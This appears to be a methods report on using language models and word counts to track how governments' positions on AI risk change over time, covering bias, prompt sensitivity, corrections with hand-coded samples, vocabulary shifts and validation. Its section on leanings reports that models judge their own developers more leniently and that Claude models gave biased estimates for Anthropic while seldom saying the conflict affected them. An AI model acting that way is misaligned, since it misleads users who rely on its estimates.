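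To check for hindsight, a researcher can score the same passages with one model trained before an event and another trained after it. The two models will also differ in other ways, so the researcher needs to score passages unrelated to the event for comparison. If the newer model scores the 2025 passages on model testing 7 points higher than the older one does, but scores the unrelated passages only 2 points higher, about 5 of those 7 points may be due to hindsight.

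Older models can have the opposite problem and doubt that recent documents are real. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) gave two Claude models news stories from after their training data ended. In at least 23 responses, the models suspected they were being tested, in one case on whether they would accept fabricated documents. A model from 2025 might similarly doubt that a real executive order would rename AI "super intelligence".

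### Different models and different prompts

Models can agree on whether a text supports a policy but disagree about why. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models read 1,260 public comments on a US proposal about what food shops must stock to accept food stamps. They tried five versions of the prompt and checked the results against 150 comments they had labelled by hand. Each model's average accuracy at identifying support or opposition in those comments was between 92.7% and 95.6%. With only 150 comments, the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

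But all four models agreed on the main theme for only 1.4% of the 1,260 comments. For 78.3%, they gave three or four different themes. Some of the disagreement arose because the models invented their own labels. When they used a list of 17 themes written by experts, full agreement rose to 29.9%. Even then, the models chose the correct theme for only 41% to 70% of the hand-labelled comments. A tracker may therefore be more reliable on whether officials want stricter rules than on whether they fear cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The two readings of the 2026 turn differ on which of these risks officials fear.

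The comments were also an easy test of stance, because people who write to an agency about a proposal usually make clear whether they support it. Executive orders are often less direct.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied whether disagreements like these lead to wrong research findings. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets using 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels produced, or reversed its direction.

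The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. For GPT-4o, the figures were:

| What the human labels showed | What GPT-4o's labels showed | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | A significant difference | 26% |
| A significant difference | No significant difference | 32% |
| A significant difference | A significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

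The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels, so it is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%.

This test is strict, because a result just inside the threshold for significance with one set of labels and just outside it with the other counts as an error. Two sets of human labels would sometimes disagree in this way too. Errors in the estimated size of differences are more worrying for a tracker. When GPT-4o's labels gave the correct direction, the estimated difference was still off by about 40% on average. Among the models from 2024 and 2025 that Baumann and colleagues tested, larger ones made fewer errors, so current models may do better. But in one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% still led to the wrong conclusion in 16% of cases.

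*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) revisits a political science study of Russian news, which had found that reports were more likely to mention officials alongside good economic news than alongside bad. When eight models labelled the same news fragments, the labels from two of them, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, produced the opposite result.

The choice of model seems to matter more than small changes to the prompt. In the food-stamp study, overlap between two lists of themes was measured on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The average was 0.13 for the same model with different prompts, but 0.03 for different models. Baumann and colleagues also found that the style of the prompt explained very little of the variation in errors. Larger prompt changes, such as redefining the ends of a scale, can matter, and probably contributed to the concentrated LLM scores that Carvão and colleagues reported.

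A researcher should use several models and a few reasonable prompts, and report every result. Three models and four prompts give twelve estimates of the change in concern between December 2025 and June 2026. If they range from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 9, the direction is fairly secure but the size is not. If four of the twelve show a fall, reporting only the average would be misleading. The researcher should choose the combinations before seeing any scores. Baumann and colleagues found that someone who picked a model and prompt afterwards could produce a significant difference in 94% of cases where the human labels showed none.

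### Models that change or disappear

Many researchers use hosted models, which a company runs on its own servers. The company can update or withdraw a model at any time, and is sometimes forced to. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of the US export controls. A tracker built on that model would have stopped working just as US policy changed.

Model updates can cause subtler problems because new versions have different biases. Finke and Casper tested whether models judge the company that made them more leniently. For all four companies whose models did, the company's newest model showed the least bias. If an update lowers a model's scores by 4 points, a tracker that switches to the new version in June will report a 4-point fall that month, even if no government changed its position.

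Le Mens and Gallego recommend downloadable models when they are about as accurate as hosted ones. The loss of accuracy can be small, as it was for Qwen3.8-27B compared with GPT-6 Luna in the British manifesto test. If a tracker changes models, it should rescore its whole archive with the new one and publish both series. A quicker check is to rescore only a set of anchors, which are passages whose position is already agreed.

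The researcher should also save the exact model version, prompt, settings and raw responses. A temperature setting of 0 makes a model choose the most likely word at each step, but does not guarantee identical answers. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran GPT-3.5 Turbo ten times at this setting, the average agreement between its labels was .78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. The two Llama models were almost perfectly consistent across runs, but the better one reached only .56 with the human coders.

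### Summarizing before scoring

Summarizing a document before scoring it, as Benoit and colleagues do, may make its position look firmer or milder than it is. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model preserves a stance when putting it into words. They gave a model one of five stances on a proposition, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and had it write an argument. The same model, without access to the earlier exchange, then had to identify the stance from the argument.

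With the standard prompts, none of the nine models tested on 112 propositions recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered it 59% of the time. Asking it to check its work as an impartial reviewer and giving it more time to reason raised this to 77.5%.

Most of GPT-5.4's errors were about how strong a stance was. It recovered "Agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but "Agree" only 14.7% of the time, usually because it read mild agreement as strong. Combining the mild and strong versions of each stance raises its success rate to about 92%, but a tracker of one administration often has to detect changes in strength. If summaries push every score a quarter further from the midpoint of 50, for example, documents that should score 40 and 60 will score 37.5 and 62.5, and a shift of 20 points will look like 25.

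Nine people also read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". When the model had to agree mildly, most readers thought all 20 of its arguments disagreed. When it had to disagree mildly, the readers recognized the mild tone, but the model later labelled the arguments as strong disagreement. So, at least for this proposition, the model made errors both in writing arguments and in labelling them.

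Liu and colleagues did not test summaries of existing documents, which should be easier to write because the model is given the original text. Summaries could still soften criticism. *DOCKET* (2026) had models write comments on proposed US rules in the role of various groups. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal, compared with 30.4% of real commenters' claims. Leaving out an objection would matter a good deal in a summary of an order that repeals a safety rule.

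The simplest test is to score a sample of documents both from the summary and passage by passage. Where the scores differ, a person should compare the summary with the original, paying particular attention to words such as "may", "shall" and "voluntary". A researcher can skip the summary for documents as short as most executive orders.

### Leanings on AI and its developers

Companies that make language models have a stake in AI policy, and their models may favour them. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models rated how favourable each answer was. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (maximum), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of favouritism.

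The effects are small, but they could still matter because the shifts a tracker looks for within one administration may be small too. Finke and Casper found no such bias in the models that did the rating, which is encouraging. But they did not tell those models which company's model had written each answer, so the finding may not hold for passages that name a company, such as one about the export controls on Anthropic.

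Changing only a company's name can also change a model's estimates. Betley and colleagues asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, in prompts where the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini slightly disfavored Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely wrote that it had affected the estimate, so asking a model to explain its score may not expose the bias. The test doesn't rank companies fairly, because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks on Claude models first.

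LLMs may also have a general bias in favor of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models predicted salaries about 10% higher when a job title was changed to one related to AI and every other detail stayed the same. A model with this bias could conceivably rate safety rules as stricter than people would, but none of these experiments had models score passages about regulation.

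If a model scores passages differently only when they name its developer, that bias would not cancel out in comparisons between years, because the government's dealings with Anthropic became an issue mainly in 2026. Researchers can test for this by replacing "Anthropic" with "OpenAI" or an invented company and scoring the passage again. Using models from several companies, as Finke and Casper suggest, also helps, though it would not reveal a bias in favor of AI that all the models share.

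### Correcting the average with hand-coded passages

If people score a random sample of the same passages, a researcher can estimate the model's average error and remove it, without knowing which of these problems caused it. This is the idea behind two statistical methods, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected mean = LLM mean + average of (human score − LLM score).

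The LLM mean covers every passage, while the second term comes only from the hand-coded sample. Because the sample is random, the model's average error in it is a fair estimate of its average error across all passages.

Suppose a model's concern scores average 60 for one administration's passages and 45 for the next administration's. People score a sample of passages from each. On average, their scores are 2 points lower than the model's in the first sample and 6 points higher in the second.

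| | First administration | Second administration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM mean | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Correction | −2 | +6 | +8 |
| Corrected mean | 58 | 51 | −7 |

More than half of the apparent fall came from the model, as we would expect if it recognized the second administration and relied on that government's reputation for dismissing AI risk.

If both corrections had been −2, the corrected means would have been 58 and 43, and the fall would still have been 15. The model's error affects the measured fall only if it differs between the periods, so the researcher needs a separate sample from each. If the two samples above were the same size, pooling them would give a single correction of +2 and means of 62 and 47. The fall would still be 15, including the part caused by the model's error.

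The sample doesn't have to give every passage the same chance of selection. Design-based supervised learning works as long as the chances are known and above zero. It gives each passage an adjusted score,

ỹᵢ = fᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the LLM's score, yᵢ is the human score, πᵢ is the passage's chance of selection, and Rᵢ is 1 if somebody coded it and 0 if not. The corrected mean is the average of the adjusted scores. For example, a researcher could hand-code every passage about mandatory testing and one in ten of the rest. Each of the latter stands for ten passages, so an error of 3 points counts as 30. Hand-coding only the passages that look wrong would not work, because the others would have no chance of selection.

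The correction applies to the average. It does not show which individual scores are wrong, and it cannot make up for documents missing from the collection.

### Small samples and human disagreement

The correction is an estimate, and it can be very uncertain when the sample is small. Suppose the differences between human and LLM scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and people code 50 passages from each administration. Each correction then has a standard error of 15/√50, or about 2.1 points, and the difference between the two corrections has a standard error of 3. The corrected fall of 7 points has a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. With 25 passages from each administration, the interval runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 15, so we couldn't be sure that concern had fallen. Passages from the same order tend to share errors, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

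The LLM scores are still useful if the model's errors vary less than the human scores. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, averaging them alone would take about 139 human-scored passages from each administration to match the precision of using 50 with the LLM scores. If the errors vary more than the human scores, the simple correction gives a noisier estimate than the human scores alone.

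Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections often performed poorly. When there was no real difference, using the models' labels without correction, or simply adding some human ones, produced a false difference in 30% to 38% of cases. One correction method reduced this to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But corrections also increased the share of real differences that the analysis missed, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no LLM labels gave the lowest overall error rate on average, about 20%. More accurate models would make the corrections less noisy, but it is still worth checking whether the LLM is needed.

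Correcting LLM scores probably doesn't make sense for US presidential orders, because people could score every relevant passage. It makes more sense for congressional hearings, where a collection can have tens of thousands of transcripts.

Human readers also disagree. In the test on abandoning AI, they matched the majority's label only 74% of the time on average. Baumann and colleagues removed texts that human coders disagreed on and treated the remaining labels as correct. A tracker of government positions can't remove such texts, because vague passages are part of the record.

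Random disagreement adds noise to the correction. Let σ be the standard deviation of the model's errors across passages and τ that of a single coder's errors. If the researcher can afford M ratings and assigns k coders to each passage, the variance of the correction is

(kσ² + τ²) / M,

which is smallest when k = 1. When there are plenty of passages, it is therefore better to code new ones than to code the same ones twice, apart from a small overlap to measure agreement. When there are few, each can have several coders.

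Biases that coders share are harder to deal with, because the correction moves the LLM's average towards the human average even if the human average is wrong. The Austrian coders also reacted to party names, so passages should be masked for people as well as models. Coders should also receive passages from different years in random order. Otherwise, a coder who becomes stricter over several weeks could create a false trend. Coders should not see the model's score before giving their own. In the food-stamp study, a human annotator changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' answers, and 12 of the new labels matched a theme that one of the models had suggested.

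## Keeping the scale comparable from year to year

Hand-coded passages can correct a language model's errors, but scores can also change when policy has not, because officials adopt new words for the same things or a different office does more of the writing.

### New words for the same technology

Trump's order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), changed the federal government's term for AI. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in new correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Statutes, regulations and documents that agencies have already issued keep the old term.

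The order takes its definition of the new term from an existing AI law, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Trump's January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) uses the same clause to define "artificial intelligence". The two orders therefore cover the same technology, and a researcher can safely merge the terms before counting words. If an LLM does the scoring, the prompt should include the definition so that the model does not apply the term's older meaning.

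The renaming expresses enthusiasm. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's claim that today's systems represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". That enthusiasm should count in the order's score, but a later memo shouldn't be scored as enthusiastic just because it uses the required term.

Merging the terms also needs care, because people use them inconsistently. Giella found that the State Department's web page on Pax Silica, a program to strengthen the AI supply chain, mentions "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicts that Congress will use "SI" only for frontier models at or near superintelligence. If he is right, the same term will mean all AI in an executive memo and only the most powerful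 systems in a bill. The federal definition could change too. According to Wiley, the order calls for Kratsios to propose a new one for Congress to enact.

Web pages cause a different problem. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable extends the new wording to speeches and websites while preserving historical records. But an agency that edits a live page can leave its original date in place. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, first published the page now called *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017) in June 2017 and modified it the day after Trump's order. A program that relied on the publication date would wrongly date the US government's use of "super intelligence" on that page to 2017.

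Companies also relabel old pages. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) used the Internet Archive to check OpenAI's article tags and found that a 2023 article first tagged "Safety & Alignment" now appears only under "Safety". A tracker should therefore save its own dated copy of every page.

A search for an organization needs to include every name it has used. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a notice from November, uses the name "CAISSI" for the center that tests frontier models. This is presumably CAISI with an extra S for "super", which would make it the center's third name in eighteen months.

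### When "safety" becomes "security"

The text in the Wordscores example scored −0.08, with "safety" as 30% of its scored words, "innovation" as 20% and "security" as 50%. If an editor replaces every "safety" with "security", the score becomes

0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0 = +0.10.

On the rescaled version, which puts the reference texts at −1 and +1, a search-and-replace moves the text from −0.09 to +0.76, more than 40% of the distance between −1 and +1.

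Counting the two words as one prevents this. The merged word scores −0.33, and both versions of the text score −0.17. But merging them assumes that officials mean nothing by switching words, and people disagree about whether that is true in two cases. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name that June.

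There is a good case that little changed. Peter Kyle, the British minister responsible, insisted that the institute's work "won't change" (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security "from the start" (Fortune, 2025). In the United States, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

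Critics saw a change of policy. Britain's institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, although Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said in 2023 that it would explore all the risks, including bias and misinformation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told The Independent that a narrower approach could leave many harms unaddressed. Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote that the American renaming marked "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

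Each side is partly right, and a tracker can show where by comparing the institutes' work instead of their names. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the British remit covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". The British change therefore looks mostly like a change of wording on frontier risk, although it did cut work on bias.

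The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the American center's tasks. It keeps voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also assigns the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It mentions covert, malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' AI systems, which is a narrower concern than Kyle's. The new task of resisting foreign regulation is evidence about the administration's view of obligation, even though American developers' own duties stayed the same.

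A new word counts as a change of position when the harms, tasks or duties attached to it also change. Coders can apply this rule by listing those items from the old and new documents, leaving out the institutes' names, and scoring the lists.

### Officials who draft with AI

Style can also drift because officials write with AI. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 40% used AI to write and edit statements, memos and reports (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*).

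The best evidence on how AI-written text affects scores comes from Congress. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through AI-detection software. It flagged about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, but 26% of the written remarks that members add to the record. The flagged texts were wordier, used "we" more often than "I", and referred less often to specific bills.

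Decker then had Claude rate the texts' ideology. In both parties, AI-written texts scored as more socially progressive than other texts, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. If drafting with AI caused all of that difference, and a quarter of the texts were AI-written, the average would move by 7.5% of the gap without anyone in Congress changing their mind. The true effect is probably smaller. Decker suspects that members choose AI for certain kinds of text, and found no such difference in substantive legislation.

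Nobody has shown a similar effect on scores for concern about AI, but the congressional result is a reason to trust changes in duties, deadlines and thresholds more than changes in tone.

### When a different office does the writing

Suppose one office's passages average 80 for caution and another's average 40. The cautious office supplies 70% of the passages in the first year and 30% in the second.

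| | Cautious office (80) | Other office (40) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70% of passages | 30% | 68 |
| Second year | 30% | 70% | 52 |

The average falls by 16 points although neither office moved. Demographers have a formula for this problem, known as a Kitagawa decomposition, which splits the change in an average into a part due to the mix and a part due to movement:

change = Σₖ (wₖ₂ − wₖ₁) × (sₖ₁ + sₖ₂)/2 + Σₖ (sₖ₂ − sₖ₁) × (wₖ₁ + wₖ₂)/2.

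Here wₖ₁ and wₖ₂ are office k's shares of the passages in the two years, and sₖ₁ and sₖ₂ are its average scores. The first sum is the change due to the mix of offices, and the second is the change due to movement in their scores. In the example, the mix accounts for −0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = −16 points, and movement accounts for none.

If the less cautious office had also risen from 40 to 50, the second year's average would be 59, a fall of 9 points. The formula would split this into −14 for the mix and +5 for movement, so the average would have fallen even though the only office that moved became more cautious.

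The split depends on a convention about which year's shares to use. Movement accounts for 3 points with the first year's shares and 7 with the second year's. The formula takes the midpoint, 5. Giving each office the same weight every year is simpler. With equal weights, the original example scores 60 in both years.

A researcher can also group texts by genre, which matters at least as much as office, and might treat the president's orders and speeches as separate groups. But every extra group makes it more likely that at least one will have no texts in some year. The AI task force that Trump set up in October 2026 has no earlier texts, so nobody can calculate how far its position has moved.

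An incomplete year can distort a series too. Wilfley and colleagues counted words such as "safe" and "safety" 687 times in OpenAI's web articles for 2024 and 322 times in those for 2025, but their collection ends in July 2025. At the same monthly rate, a full year would have had about 550, a fall of 20% rather than more than half.

A change in the mix can reflect a real change in policy, because a president may be making policy by handing a subject to a different office. Denford and colleagues treat the membership of the federal council of AI officers as an indicator of how each administration wanted to govern. Biden's 17 members had backgrounds ranging from science and health to budgeting and law, while Trump's nine were more concentrated in cybersecurity, data and operations. If the security agencies start writing most of the government's documents on frontier AI, the researcher should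 find out whether the president gave them the job or they merely publish more. A tracker should therefore report both parts of the formula.

### Passages that hold the scale still

An anchor passage's position can't change, so any systematic change in the anchors' scores between rounds must come from the scorer. In the earlier notation, this change estimates b₂ − b₁, the drift in the method's bias.

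They can also correct it. Suppose two sets of anchors averaged 20 and 80 in the first round, but average 30 and 80 after the company updates its model. The new model has squeezed the lower part of the scale. A straight line that restores both sets to their old values is

adjusted score = 1.2 × new score − 16,

so a new passage that scores 55 becomes 50. With more anchors, the researcher would fit the line to all of them and check that no single anchor has a large influence on it.

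A small set of anchors can reveal only large drifts. If the change in an anchor's score between rounds has a standard deviation of 8 points, the average change across 20 anchors has a standard error of 1.8, and a drift of less than about 3.5 points could be noise. Rescoring takes little effort, so it makes sense to use more than 20 anchors when enough suitable passages exist. The anchors should cover the whole scale and include texts from both administrations.

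Anchors from 2023 provide no information about words that officials adopted in 2026. Wordscores is the clearest example because it gives an old text the same score every time, as long as the reference texts stay the same. The anchors would therefore look stable even if a new official term had made recent documents impossible to compare with old ones.

One solution is to write each anchor in two versions that differ only in vocabulary, such as "Developers must test AI models for safety" and "Developers must test Super Intelligence models for security". If the second versions score 6 points lower on average, the new words could account for about 6 points of an apparent fall in caution. Readers would first have to agree that both versions express the same position, and observers of the renamed institutes were divided on that same question.

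### Descriptions of hypothetical governments

Experts who rate governments can drift as well. "Strict" may mean one thing to them in 2025 and another after a year of export controls and emergency shutdowns. Survey researchers deal with this by asking people to rate short descriptions of imaginary cases, called anchoring vignettes, alongside the real one. For obligation, two vignettes might be:

- Country A asks developers to share test results before release, but they may refuse.
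- Country B requires developers to test their models and report the results to the government.

Suppose an expert gives these ratings.

| | Country A | Country B | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 2026 | 20 | 50 | 35 |

From 2025 to 2026, the expert's rating of the United States falls by 5 points, while the ratings of vignettes A and B both fall by 10. The wording of the vignettes hasn't changed, so the expert now has a higher standard for strictness. The rating of the United States was a third of the way from A to B in 2025 and is halfway in 2026, so the expert also thinks the country has become stricter.

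This works only if the expert judges the imaginary and real governments by the same standard, and understands each description the same way in both years. The standard could easily differ, since an expert who distrusts Trump may judge the United States more harshly than Country A. If several experts take part, they also need to understand the descriptions the same way as each other. Describing concrete duties helps, whereas experts could each interpret a phrase such as "a responsible approach to safety" differently.

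An LLM can rate the same vignettes in every round, although the real passages still need masking.

### Comparing like with like

Matching avoids some of these problems by comparing documents that the same office wrote for the same purpose. The closest match between the two administrations is a pair of memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies should use AI. OMB issued the first, M-24-10, under Biden in March 2024. Trump ordered OMB to revise and reissue that policy (Fortune, 2025), and it issued the replacement, M-25-21, in April 2025.

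| | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* | *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* |
| Uses that need special safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Main safeguards | Impact assessment, testing, monitoring and human oversight, with extra checks for algorithmic discrimination | Impact assessment, testing, monitoring and human oversight |
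| If a tool does not comply | The agency must stop using it unless it gets a waiver or an extension | The agency must stop using it unless it gets a waiver |

The memos have the same author, legal form and audience, so a difference between them is good evidence of a change in how the White House wanted agencies to use AI.

The two memos also show how badly word counts can mislead. The first memo repeatedly used the labels "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". When OMB replaced them with "high-impact", counts of "safety" and "rights" would have fallen steeply, even though most of the safeguards remained. OMB did remove the checks for discrimination, but someone would have to read the list of safeguards to find that change.

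Yet the memos contain little about frontier risk. They govern how agencies use AI, in tasks such as deciding who receives a benefit, and they exempt national security systems. They can class a simple program that ranks job applicants as "high-impact", but they don't cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon if no agency uses it. On the obligation scale for developers, nearly every passage in both memos would get "no position". A researcher who scored them on a general scale of caution and added the result to a series on frontier risk would be adding a measure of policy on agencies' own use of AI.

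They also say nothing about the second turn, because both predate it. Policy on frontier AI is so new that close matches are rare.

### How uncertain the change is

Even with a stable scale, we need to know how large a change could arise by chance. Many programs estimate this by resampling. They draw passages at random from the collection, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the collection, and then recalculate the average. They repeat this a thousand times or more and report how widely the averages vary.

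Because the government could have issued different documents, it is better to draw whole documents first and then draw passages within each one. If J documents have m passages each, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(σ_d² / J + σ_p² / (J × m)),

where σ_d is the standard deviation between documents and σ_p is the standard deviation between passages within a document.

With four documents of 50 passages each, σ_d of 10 points and σ_p of 15, the standard error is 1.1 points if we count only variation between passages, and 5.1 if we also count variation between documents. A change between two such periods would need to exceed about 14 points to stand out from the noise, compared with 3 points if we had resampled only passages.

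Resampling is unreliable with so few documents. Four documents can form only 35 different resamples, and the method understates the part of the standard error due to variation between documents by about 13%. Showing the four document averages individually would let readers see whether a single document produces the result.

### Dating a turn

Scores can place a change in direction only somewhere between two documents. If a researcher scores only executive orders on how to treat AI developers, the obligation score changed direction sometime in the 173 days between December 11, 2025 and June 2, 2026. Adding speeches would narrow that window, but a difference in genre could then be mistaken for a change in position.

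The date of signing may also differ from the date of the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had postponed the signing in late May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. A tracker that recorded this concern would show the government moving away from oversight and then, within two weeks, towards it. Officials had been discussing a review of new models since the spring, so the government's position probably shifted over a few months of argument rather than on a single date.

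Software can search for the date that best divides a series into a lower and a higher part, but in a short series it will often find such a date by chance. Suppose a researcher has six documents and decides in advance to compare the first three with the last three. If the scores were in random order, with no ties, there would be a 5% chance that the last three were all higher than the first three. If the researcher instead accepts any date after which every score is higher than every earlier score, the chance rises to 36%. If a fall counts as well, the chance is 72%.

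With four documents, two on each side of a date chosen in advance, even a perfect separation, with both later documents scoring higher than both earlier ones, would happen by chance one time in six. No scoring method, however accurate, can fix this. The researcher can still choose a plausible date before scoring, such as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then check whether texts on each side differ in the expected direction. The researcher could reasonably report that concern rose between February and June 2026, but the documents alone can't support a claim that it rose in April.

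## Checking the scores against people, votes and later actions

A scale can stay the same from year to year and still measure the wrong thing. A tracker might give strict documents high scores only because they tend to come from one party, or from lawyers. Researchers look for four kinds of evidence that a score measures an actor's position: it agrees with expert coders, it agrees with other measures of the same position, it is distinct from party, genre and attention, and it helps predict what the actor does next.

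### Four kinds of evidence

Before comparing a program with expert coders, a researcher needs to know how well the coders agree with each other. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had two people judge whether AI policies would benefit or harm particular organizations. The annotators could also answer "neutral" or "uncertain". They gave the same answer for 65 of 90 pairs of policies and organizations, or 72%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

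κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of pairs on which they agreed and c is the share we would expect by chance, here about 31%. The result is 0.60.

Most of the disagreement was about whether a policy had a clear effect. When both annotators chose benefit or harm, they made the same choice in 39 of 41 pairs. In the other 49 pairs, at least one annotator chose neutral or uncertain, and they agreed on only 26. Coders using a stance scale would probably have similar trouble deciding which passages express no position, so researchers should report agreement on that decision separately.

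Agreement with another measure is more convincing when the two are unlikely to share the same errors. Two language models can both give an executive order the wrong score because of its cheerful tone. A vote or survey answer has its own weaknesses, but it doesn't depend on the order's tone.

To test whether a score is separate from party, we can check how well it agrees with experts once we allow for party. If r_se is the correlation between the scores and the experts' ratings, and r_sp and r_ep are the correlations of each with party, the correlation that remains is

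(r_se − r_sp × r_ep) / √((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_ep²)).

Scores that correlate at 0.6 with the experts' ratings could still give almost no information about which Democrats or which Republicans are stricter. If the scores correlate at 0.8 with party and the experts' ratings at 0.7, the correlation between scores and ratings falls to 0.09 after controlling for party. A correlation with party is not a fault in itself, because the parties may really disagree.

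The effects of genre and attention are easier to test directly. A researcher can rewrite a speech as an order without changing its content, or add paragraphs about data centres to an order on model testing, and check that the position score doesn't change.

Predicting later actions is the hardest test for a score, because what governments do depends on events, money and other people as well as on their positions. A score can therefore measure a position accurately and still predict actions badly.

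### Two attempts to map Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for public statements on AI by each member of Congress. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member takes AGI (artificial general intelligence), how much they worry that AI threatens humanity's existence, and how much they focus on competition with China. Repeating the experiment would cost about $300. Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, and the post leaves them out of its charts.

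Taking AGI seriously had no obvious relation to ideology. The chart for existential risk looked "mostly like noise", but most of the members with the strongest concern were Democrats. The post lists 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. The parties are almost equally represented, but their stances differ. The post describes ten of the 11 on the Democratic side as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the Republicans, one of them with a "maybe". Most of the other Republicans were on the list because they feared losing an AI race to China.

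The China scale mixes attention with stance. Members who don't mention China score 0, as do those who think China is irrelevant. Members who cite relations with China as one motive among several score 50, which could describe both a senator who wants to outpace China and one who wants a treaty with it. The post also treats silence inconsistently, since it drops members who are silent on AI but gives a 0 to those who are silent on China.

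There is little evidence that these scores are valid. The post's author checked the quotes and spot-checked some of the scores, which would catch invented quotes but would not show how often experts agree with GPT-4o. The author also averaged GPT-4o's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 90 and a 40% probability to a score of 30, the member gets 66. This reduces random variation but hides that the model gave substantial probability to two very different scores.

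The author also thought that the most worried members of Congress might be at both ideological extremes. A reader replied that this could be an illusion, because Congress has few moderates. If 5% of each group were very worried, the chart would show 15 dots near the top for 300 members towards the extremes, but only four for 80 moderates.

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, sorted 256 members by hand as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. She usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored safeguards or made sceptical remarks, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. She classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as positive and fewer than 15% as critical. Among the Democrats, she classed nearly 60% as critical and fewer than 15% as positive.

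The two studies mostly measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether AI is a partisan issue. Under Mathur's rules, a Democrat who wants to protect state AI laws counts as critical and a Republican who wants faster permits for AI infrastructure counts as positive, even if neither has an opinion on AGI. Her categories mainly measure what this report calls obligation and pace, on which the parties differ. The LessWrong post measured attention to AGI and found no partisan difference, but where it measured concern, it also found a partisan lean.

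Other differences may have contributed. Mathur's study covers fewer members, and sponsorship is partisan evidence because members often sponsor bills with party colleagues. The LessWrong post compares members by ideology, and some of its evidence is old, such as the 2023 podcast that led it to list the Republican Dan Crenshaw. Having the same coders answer both questions about the same dated statements would show how much of the gap comes from the questions.

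### When officials object to their scores

Mathur emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. About a dozen Democrats then moved from "critical" to "mixed".

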